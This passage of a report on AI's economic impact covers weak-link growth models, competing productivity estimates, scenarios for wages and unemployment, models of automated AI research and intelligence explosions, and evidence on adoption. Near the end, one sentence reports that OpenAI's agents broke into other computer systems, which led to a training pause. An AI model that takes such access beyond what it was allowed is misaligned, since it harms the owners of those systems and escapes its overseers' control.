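The cost disease also creates a strong incentive to remove weak links. In the accounting office, reviewing ends up taking 99 percent of spending, so a company that automated reviewing could compete for nearly all the money in the trade. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti leave out this incentive. In their model, a new idea improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real inventors can concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back. Coey adds that the model leaves out digital workers, whose number could grow through investment, and any separate process by which AI improves AI. He admits he has not built a better model.

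*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which automation outpaces the cost disease. Machines learn tasks from data, and when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, investment shifts towards those where data is scarce. Machines then become productive at new tasks about as fast as at old ones. The model does not establish that nurses' or electricians' work generates the data machines would need.

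Experience gives reasons to doubt that a high price for a task will be enough to get it automated, since the price attracts inventors but does not make the task easier. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that construction and many services have resisted efforts to make them more efficient, although they absorb a growing share of income. The rewards for success have been large all along. Jones mentions self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after robot vehicles competed in a desert race in 2005.

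Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that this history concerns machines built for one purpose, while AI now learns skills that transfer between tasks. The data behind Jones and Tonetti's estimates end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the change. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical human at general work around 2030 and the economy to grow at least 30 percent a year by 2040. In Jones's more recent simulations, growth reaches only 13 percent by then, even in the fast case.

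The 2030 date looks too early for an economy-wide effect, even if the robots work, because factories would be making at most millions of them by then. Bayesian Investor also thinks the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. It would stop mattering for wages and the speed of automation, but energy, land and minerals can be weak links too, and with a low elasticity, a shortage of any of them would limit output just as much.

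### Evidence that would decide the matter

Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies whose preferred estimate of the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.3, and two recent papers that put it at 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Because firms can automate in response to higher wages, these figures should overstate the elasticity between tasks. Even modest differences in that elasticity greatly change how much automation raises output. If a third of the economy became infinitely productive and nobody changed jobs, output would rise by 14 percent at an elasticity of 0.25, by 50 percent at 0.5 and by 238 percent at 0.75.

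Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates much larger effects, with the economy doubling in its most conservative scenario and growing more than tenfold in an optimistic one. These estimates rely on signs that remote and in-person work substitute easily for each other, such as how quickly offices moved online during the pandemic. That evidence seems weak here, because the pandemic showed that people could do many of the same tasks from home, not that a firm could make up for a missing electrician with more software.

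All these estimates also come from modest price changes, whereas AI could make some tasks thousands of times cheaper. A better test would be to compare the share of spending that goes to a task AI already does well, such as routine translation, before and after its price collapsed. If the share fell, as it did for computers, the elasticity is below one. Total spending on AI cannot be used to test this, because it also rises whenever AI learns new tasks.

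Pay for neighbouring tasks would also help test the objection. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones reports that there are now more radiologists and they earn more. This fits the weak-link view, since radiologists do much besides reading scans. The case for a low elasticity would be strong if pay kept climbing for the parts of a job that AI cannot do and firms found no way to use less of them. Firms redesigning their work to need fewer reviewers, electricians or radiologists per unit of output would weaken that case.

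## Estimates when AI takes over only part of the work

Economists can estimate AI's effect over the next few years without settling whether it will ever do every task. Most of their estimates rest on the same formula:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

If an accounting office spends 10 percent of its budget on posting invoices and AI cuts that cost by 30 percent, the office can produce the same accounts for 3 percent less. Hulten's theorem (1978) extends this arithmetic to a whole economy with efficient markets. It is an approximation that works best for small savings, because large ones change how people divide their spending between tasks.

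### Why two estimates differ tenfold

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the formula to AI in 2024 and predicted that it would add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual TFP growth. Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula in *AI and Growth* and got almost 0.7. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their four inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Yearly gain after switching this input too |
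|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20 percent | 60 percent | 0.20 points |
| Share of those where AI is worth its cost | 23 percent | 50 percent | 0.43 points |
| Labour cost saved | 27 percent | 40 percent | 0.64 points |
| Labour's share of the cost of the work | 53.5 percent | 57 percent | 0.68 points |

Acemoglu's inputs give 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's give 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent. The last column starts from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year and replaces his inputs with Aghion and Bunel's, working down the table.

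The share of exposed tasks makes the largest difference. Acemoglu took his figure from a study of whether a language model could greatly shorten each task. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study of the abilities that jobs require, which found about 60 percent of American work exposed. That study did not measure the exposed share of GDP, so they assumed it was similar.

Both estimates rely on research into computer vision for the share of tasks in which AI would be worth its cost. That research found that AI would pay for itself in only 23 percent of the vision tasks that American firms could give it. Acemoglu used that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent after ten years.

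To estimate labour savings, Acemoglu averaged two studies of workers using AI. Aghion and Bunel added a third, in which programmers became 56 percent more productive. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel also used the labour share from Acemoglu's early draft, which is slightly higher than the share MIT Stone Center lists. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) discussed the draft's total of 0.71 percent, which still circulates.

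Acemoglu then lowered his estimate to less than 0.55 percent over the decade, because he expects AI to do worse on what he calls hard tasks. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) explains that an easy task has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. For an accountant, reconciling a bank statement is an easy task. Advising a business owner on whether to buy another van is a hard one, because the answer depends on many particulars and nobody may ever know if the advice was right. Acemoglu had not changed his mind by June 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026).

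Aghion and Bunel compared their result with the effects of two earlier technologies. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points when electricity spread in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 percentage points in the American computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. A similar increase from AI would be somewhat larger than their formula predicts. But this comparison assumes that AI will resemble technologies that raised productivity, and much of the dispute is about whether it will.

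Even an extra 0.7 percentage points of productivity growth a year would not transform the economy. Syverson (2026) calculates that if American productivity growth rose from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, GDP per head after a decade would be 7 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. He calls that substantial but "hardly unprecedented", since productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004. Aghion and Bunel also expect the extra growth to end once firms have finished adopting AI.

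### Which inputs AI progress has overtaken

The cost assumptions have become the least realistic. Acemoglu's estimate that AI would be worth using for 23 percent of exposed tasks assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that costs fall 22 percent a year, which is far too slow for language models, whose price at a fixed level of performance has fallen at least fivefold a year. If costs halve each year, the vision research implies that AI would be worth using for about 80 percent of exposed tasks within a decade. Replacing only the 23 percent in Acemoglu's calculation with 80 percent raises his estimate to 0.23 points a year.

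The 20 percent figure for exposed tasks also looks low. By late 2025, people were already making significant use of one company's model, Claude, for tasks that make up about 14 percent of American work, even counting help with a task as half of doing it. It would be surprising if AI gained only another 6 points by 2034.

The 27 percent saving has held up better. Recent field trials and results from leading firms suggest that AI makes people 35 to 57 percent more productive at the tasks they use it for, which means a cost saving of 26 to 36 percent. Estimates from conversations with Claude show a much higher gain, roughly fivefold. *AI Economics* (2026) reports an estimated effect on the whole economy of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, based on Anthropic's usage data. People probably bring Claude the tasks it does best, though, so those savings may not be typical. Agents that complete whole tasks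 could raise the average, but *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, describes them as too new to show up in the data.

Low estimates can also be right for reasons other than cost. If AI is cheap and capable but firms are slow to use it, 23 percent might be a good guess for the share of exposed tasks that AI actually does.

Another objection is that the formula covers too little. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but sets aside the most important ones. Aghion and Bunel openly leave out the automation of research. The formula also leaves out investment, which can make GDP rise much more than TFP.

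### A model with investment, wages and unemployment

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds the formula into a model of the American economy up to the start of 2030. The model separates cognitive workers from everyone else, such as electricians and cooks, and AI affects only cognitive work. The cognitive group includes managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, and makes up 62 percent of employment. The division is crude, since doctors and teachers count as cognitive workers although they do much of their work away from a computer.

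The work comes from the Anthropic Institute. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* describes Anton Korinek and Peter McCrory as economists at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Charles Jones, of Jones and Tonetti, is at Stanford. An AI developer benefits when people expect its product to matter, so readers have good reason to examine the inputs. Korinek and colleagues publish all of them and the equations. Acemoglu and other outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

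The three scenarios diverge from a shared starting point in mid-2026, when AI can affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks and people use it for a tenth of that work.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
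| Share of AI use that replaces human work | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent. As a share of cognitive work alone, that is about 6, 19 or 48 percent.

In the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, where 0.6 is the labour share and 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, representing a 57 percent gain. TFP rises by about 3 percent. GDP rises more, by 8.3 percent, because automation makes capital more useful and investors build 14 percent more of it. Comparing this GDP figure with Acemoglu's TFP figure would exaggerate the disagreement. Spread over six years, the TFP gain is about 0.5 percentage points a year, slightly less than Aghion and Bunel predicted.

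| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| GDP growth per year (2.0 percent without AI) | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Labour share (60 percent without AI) | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
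| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Cognitive unemployment (2.9 percent without AI) | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Total unemployment (3.8 percent without AI) | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so ordinary figures today do not rule out the extreme one.

### What happens to workers in the extreme scenario

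Electricians gain in the extreme scenario for the same reason that weak links hold back growth. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution at 0.5, so a richer economy cannot easily replace wiring with more software. Demand for electricians therefore rises, while AI does not increase the supply of their work. Meanwhile, cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent from its mid-2026 level.

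A laid-off accountant cannot quickly become an electrician. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in normal times, an unemployed worker's search outside her own group of occupations is only 17 percent as effective as a search within it. They lower this to 4 percent in the extreme scenario because so many people would be looking for the same jobs. The 4 percent figure is an assumption, since AI has not yet displaced enough workers for anyone to measure it.

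Another uncertain assumption is how quickly pay adjusts, though cognitive workers as a group lose heavily whether it adjusts quickly or slowly. If cognitive wages adjusted at once, they would end up 42 percent below their path without AI, but cognitive unemployment would be only 2.6 percent. If they adjusted very slowly, they would end up 3 percent above that path, but cognitive unemployment would reach 24 percent.

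The average wage depends on how easily the economy can add capital. It rises by 9.7 percent in the main version of the extreme scenario. If investment responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, the average wage falls by 9.2 percent, because owners of scarce chips and buildings take more of the gain.

Total labour income in the main version is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because workers receive 45 percent of income instead of 60 but the economy is 1.32 times as large. Owners of capital therefore receive nearly all of the increase in GDP, and their income rises by 81 percent. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. That is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, and no country has ever made transfers on that scale in response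 to a new technology.

### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new occupation. About half expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expected it to be able to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by then, and 40 percent said this would never happen.

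The median respondent expected AI to master six of the eight tasks by 2030 but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. When Korinek and colleagues ran the answers through their model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, very close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* adds that about a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

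That match depends on how the survey measured ability. Mastering six of the eight tasks translates into 71 percent of cognitive work, but when cognitive workers estimated how much of their own working time would go to tasks that AI could do as well as they could, the median answer was 27 percent. Using that answer for everyone would mean AI could do about 17 percent of all tasks, below even the modest scenario. People may underestimate the threat to their own jobs, or they may know that their jobs involve work the eight tasks leave out. The survey measures public opinion, so it is weak evidence about what AI will do.

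### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their three scenarios and say that none can be ruled out today. They also leave out several factors that could change the results a great deal.

The model leaves out robots, and capable ones would raise growth while threatening the occupations that displaced office workers are supposed to move into. It also leaves out shortfalls in demand. If laid-off workers stopped spending, shops and restaurants would lay off staff too, and unemployment would rise further. In the model, a displaced accountant who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full pay from the first day, which understates her loss.

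The model also leaves out politics and catastrophes. Voters might block data centres or demand a pause, governments might support displaced workers, and AI might cause a disaster that makes these calculations irrelevant. Automated research has only a small effect by 2030 in the model, because it omits ways that research and automation could speed each other up.

Anthropic reports that economists who read the draft disagreed. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what is already visible in the data. The omissions affect the results in different directions, so the results could be too high or too low.

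### Which scenarios would be transformative

The modest scenario clearly would not be transformative, since its extra GDP is worth about ten months of ordinary growth.

The substantial scenario is closer to electricity than to the Industrial Revolution. Growth of 5.4 percent would exceed that of the best year of the dot-com boom, and the labour share would fall almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. But an economy 8 percent larger would still be familiar. Korinek and colleagues' estimates stop at 2030, and more change could follow. If AI went on to do all cognitive work with the same gain per task, and investment had time to catch up, then by their equations the economy would be nearly twice as large as it would be without AI.

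The extreme scenario would be transformative if it lasted. Its growth rate is about half the usual threshold for explosive growth, but 15 years at that rate would make the economy ten times as large. A few such years followed by a return to 2 percent growth would be a severe shock, but probably not a second Industrial Revolution.

This scenario is less clearly possible without superintelligence. Anthropic thinks it would probably require fast adoption and AI that repeatedly improves itself. But the scenario assumes that AI does just under half of cognitive work and more than doubles productivity where people use it, which does not require AI that is better than the best human experts. Self-improvement matters mainly for reaching that point by 2030. If it took until 2040, AI could take over the same work with much less unemployment, because people would have more time to retrain and fewer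 would be looking for new work at once.

Society could therefore face severe disruption while people still did most cognitive work. Unemployment of 11.9 percent would exceed the peak after the 2008 financial crisis, and cognitive workers would be hit hardest.

Workers could be worse off even if AI did far less. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which AI does only about a fifth of cognitive work, as in the substantial scenario. But in this case AI mostly replaces people, creates no new tasks for them and arrives when capital is hard to expand. GDP is 7.2 percent higher, yet total labour income is lower than it would be without AI. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the gain.

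## Automating research and the step towards superintelligence

Most near-term estimates treat AI as a cheaper way to do existing work. AI that did research could have a wider effect, because research produces ideas, and any number of people can use an idea at once. An accountant who reconciles a company's books helps that company, but if she invents a quicker way to do it, every accountant can adopt it. More researchers can therefore raise output throughout the economy. But the easiest discoveries tend to come first, so maintaining the same pace of progress takes more and more research.

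### The equation for new ideas

In 1995 Charles Jones combined these effects in an equation that several recent models of automated AI research take as their starting point. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the existing stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent β is above zero, because later ideas are harder to find. Dividing by A gives

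growth rate of ideas = δ × L^λ / A^β.

If λ and β both equal one, doubling the stock of ideas halves its growth rate unless the number of researchers also doubles. In the long run, the stock of ideas grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu use a ratio of 0.32 for the whole economy, which means research effort has to grow about three times as fast as productivity.

No country can increase its number of human researchers like that forever. The number of AI researchers depends instead on how many chips a developer has and how efficiently its software uses them. Ord writes this as L = C × A, where C is compute and A now stands for the efficiency of AI software. The equation becomes

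growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up progress, but developing it uses up the easier ideas. With a fixed amount of compute, progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

Suppose β is 0.4 and software efficiency takes a year to double. If λ is 0.6, the next doubling takes 10.4 months and the one after that 9.1, and the formula reaches infinity in just under eight years. If λ is 0.32, the next two doublings take 12.7 and 13.4 months, and progress gradually slows. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. Something outside the model must interrupt the growth before it reaches that point.

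### When automated research makes growth explode

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to an economy with several research sectors. They find that automation strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector helps research in another. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, a richer economy can spend more on research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

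A simplified example shows how the loops add up. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 1.25. Software that is 1 percent more efficient provides 1 percent more AI researchers, but new ideas become harder to find, so keeping up the pace takes 1.25 percent more researchers. With better software alone, progress slows. If the better software also raises output enough to pay for 0.3 percent more compute, research effort rises by 1.3 percent, which is more than the 1.25 percent needed, and growth accelerates.

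Davidson and colleagues run a simulation based on trends in AI progress. They assume that AI does all software research, which no developer has achieved, and that automation in other sectors reaches only 5 percent. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. Tasks that AI cannot do would hold back research just as weak links hold back production, but they find that this does not prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Nobody yet knows whether AI will do so.

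### Why another model finds almost no effect by 2030

In the Anthropic Institute's model, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Anton Korinek is an author of both studies, so the gap between their results reflects different assumptions more than different schools of thought.

Korinek and colleagues assume that AI increases research effort, which adds a little to the stock of ideas each year. Suppose new ideas normally raise productivity by 1 percent a year and AI increases research effort by 20 percent. The yearly gain rises to at most 1.2 percent, so after three years productivity is only about 0.6 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

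The studies also consider different kinds of research. Korinek and colleagues model research across the whole economy, where physical tasks such as laboratory work continue to limit progress. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research, which takes place almost entirely on computers.

The most important difference is that Korinek and colleagues leave out feedback. They set the path of AI's abilities in advance for each scenario, so faster research cannot produce better AI that then automates more research. They acknowledge that this rules out an explosion in their model, and they call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. Their result is good evidence that ordinary research will not transform the economy within four years, but it doesn't show whether AI research will lead to an explosion.

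### How much research AI does now

AI developers have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that when researchers gave its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

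OpenAI described its methods in an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear and sorted tasks by how long a person would probably need. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities. The success rates cover only tasks that researchers thought worth giving to an agent, so they probably overstate how much of all research AI could do.

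Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from general instructions while a person supervised. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated the work was on a scale developed by Epoch AI. None of the work was rated fully autonomous.

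A developer that uses its own model to grade that model's contribution could easily misjudge the size of the contribution. The rise since February is more informative, provided that Anthropic rated both months the same way. Even then, the model's share of the work could overstate its share of the progress, because the remaining tasks may be the ones that matter most.

Choosing experiments is a good candidate for such a task. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems can in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. One automated system generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced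 OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

Mathematics shows how much research AI can produce at once. Genewein and colleagues list a recent batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated with AI. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. No human research group could write that many papers at once. Mathematics is also unusually easy to speed up because mathematicians can check proofs without a laboratory.

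### Is AI already speeding up AI?

Research activity can increase without speeding up progress. The evaluation group METR tried to measure progress itself over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

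The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the benchmarks also have clear answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. Still, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

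### Why the human-level stage could be short

AI able to do nearly all paid work could also do AI research, since that is paid work too. If it sped up that research, it might produce superintelligence before its other effects had time to spread. This is a difficulty for the argument that widely capable AI could transform society without superintelligence.

Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect the stage before superintelligence to be short. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They think AI research may be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over, because it happens on computers, often has clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best. Superintelligence could then arrive before AI had learned to do most other jobs.

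Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert AI researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. If efficiency kept improving at its current rate, the AI workforce would then grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

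Returns to research may also be high enough to keep the loop going. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. These figures correspond to λ/β in the equation, and a value above one means progress accelerates once AI supplies all the effort. If returns stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

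In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of recent AI progress into one year. Their estimate allows for uncertainty about the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the limits of efficiency. That would be a drastic acceleration, but three years of progress might not be enough to go from human-level AI to superintelligence.

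### Why it could last for years

AI systems that do research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. Ten times as many of them could consider ten times as many ideas, but they could not test that many on the same chips. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if the compute needed for useful experiments grows in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether it does. Researchers can sometimes predict large-scale results from small experiments, and they could learn more from the same chips by choosing experiments better.

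Data may be a longer-lasting limit. After 2028, the amount of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have found a way around this in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass a test. There is often no such quick test in biology, or for advice to a client on whether to buy a van. AI might therefore become far better than people at mathematics and at improving AI but remain ordinary elsewhere, in which case it would not yet be superintelligent by this report's definition.

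Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. Ord calls the time from one AI system to its improved successor the generation time, and shows that progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each generation took three months and made AI software twice as efficient, efficiency would rise 16-fold in one year and 256-fold in two, which is extremely fast but still finite. Developers can shorten the generation time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though it is unclear how far that can go.

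Ord also criticises the standard equation for making the outcome depend too neatly on a single exponent. If A grew at a rate proportional to A × log A, for instance, it would grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Data from the early part of an acceleration could fit several such formulas equally well.

The estimates of returns to research are uncertain too. They come from only three areas of AI, and returns may fall as software approaches the limits of efficiency. Genewein and colleagues expect this kind of growth to follow an S-shaped curve eventually, but say nobody knows where it will start to flatten. If each equal step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, even rapid growth in compute would produce only steady progress.

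Developers could also slow down on purpose. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into other computer systems. But when it later restricted work on its Astra models, researchers used most of the freed chips for experiments on other models. Limiting one model may therefore delay progress much less than it seems to.

Researchers disagree about how to weigh these considerations. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading AI companies. Company researchers see unpublished results, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join those companies.

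The case for a short stage depends on having all three of full automation, high returns and enough compute for experiments. METR's rough doubling suggests that the feedback loop has begun, but it is far from a tenfold acceleration. The stage therefore seems more likely to last several years than several months, although the evidence is too limited to rule out the shorter period.

### What remains of the argument in each case

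The argument fully applies if the stage before superintelligence is long. Businesses would have years to adopt cheap copies of human-level AI in their offices, and factories would have time to build robots. This could transform the economy even if automated research achieved less than expected. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research would speed up the transformation but might not be enough to cause it.

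If the stage of human-level AI is short, such AI would still have been enough to transform society, but that claim is less useful as a forecast. Superintelligence might change conditions before wages had time to follow the paths in the economic models. Most of the transformation would also come from superintelligence, with human-level AI as the means of building it. Someone who expected a calm future because superintelligence seemed remote would be even more mistaken.

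Society might still go through something like a human-level stage after superintelligence exists. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The public might then work alongside human-level AI for years while those organizations used much stronger systems internally. Chan and colleagues add that even with superhuman AI, experiments, supply chains and regulators would delay new technology from reaching most people.

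A rapid feedback loop might also at first produce more AI workers rather than cleverer ones. Ord points out that the standard equation describes a "labour explosion", because A measures how efficiently AI runs, not its intelligence. In that model, the number of human-level AI workers could grow enormously without any of them becoming superintelligent. Ord expects developers to pursue both intelligence and efficiency, so the two would probably rise together, but the first economic effects could come largely from having more AI workers.

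## How fast AI spreads, and what jobs and output show so far

AI changes the economy only when people put it to work, which can take much longer than building it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect adoption to take decades even if the technology keeps improving quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes this case and has become a standard reply to predictions of sudden upheaval.

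Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to have large effects. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in Asterisk with forecasters who expect much faster change, they say AI could eventually automate most mental work, as the Industrial Revolution did with physical work. The two groups disagree about the speed and kind of change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be gradual, with people staying in control of AI and spending more of their time deciding what it should do. The change could still be transformative by this report's definition, since the Industrial Revolution also took generations.

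### From invention to widespread use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and society gradually adapts. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives a separate measure and separate causes of delay for each stage.

| Stage | Example | Measure | Causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
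| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Products are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

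A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to the later stages. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

AI adoption is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old. A newer tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution is reasonable. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

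Other delays come from how organisations work. Much of what the staff of an accounting office know, such as which client always sends invoices late, is not written down. AI has to learn such things separately in each office, and privacy rules may stop a developer from using what it learns in one office to help others.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will take decades to spread doesn't assume that AI progress will stall. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that people should not become more sympathetic to their view when a model disappoints, or more sceptical of it when there is a breakthrough. Evidence about their forecast has to come mainly from how people use AI and from the economy.

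Narayanan and Kapoor do accept one test based on ability. They agree that their view would have failed if developers built and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade. The joint statement defines this as AI that can do virtually everything people do, at the level of top humans but faster and cheaper. Both sides expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not discover new science independently. AI has already exceeded the second prediction, at least in mathematics, where it solved many open problems in 2026. This has had no obvious effect on employment so far, as one would expect if ability and economic impact are separate stages.

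### Objections to a forecast of decades

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from critics at the AI Futures Project, argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption, not cautious institutions. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis detector, while its doctors consult a chatbot without asking anyone. The project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

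The results of surveys on AI use depend heavily on the question asked. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. They also point out that having access to AI, or having tried it, is different from relying on it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

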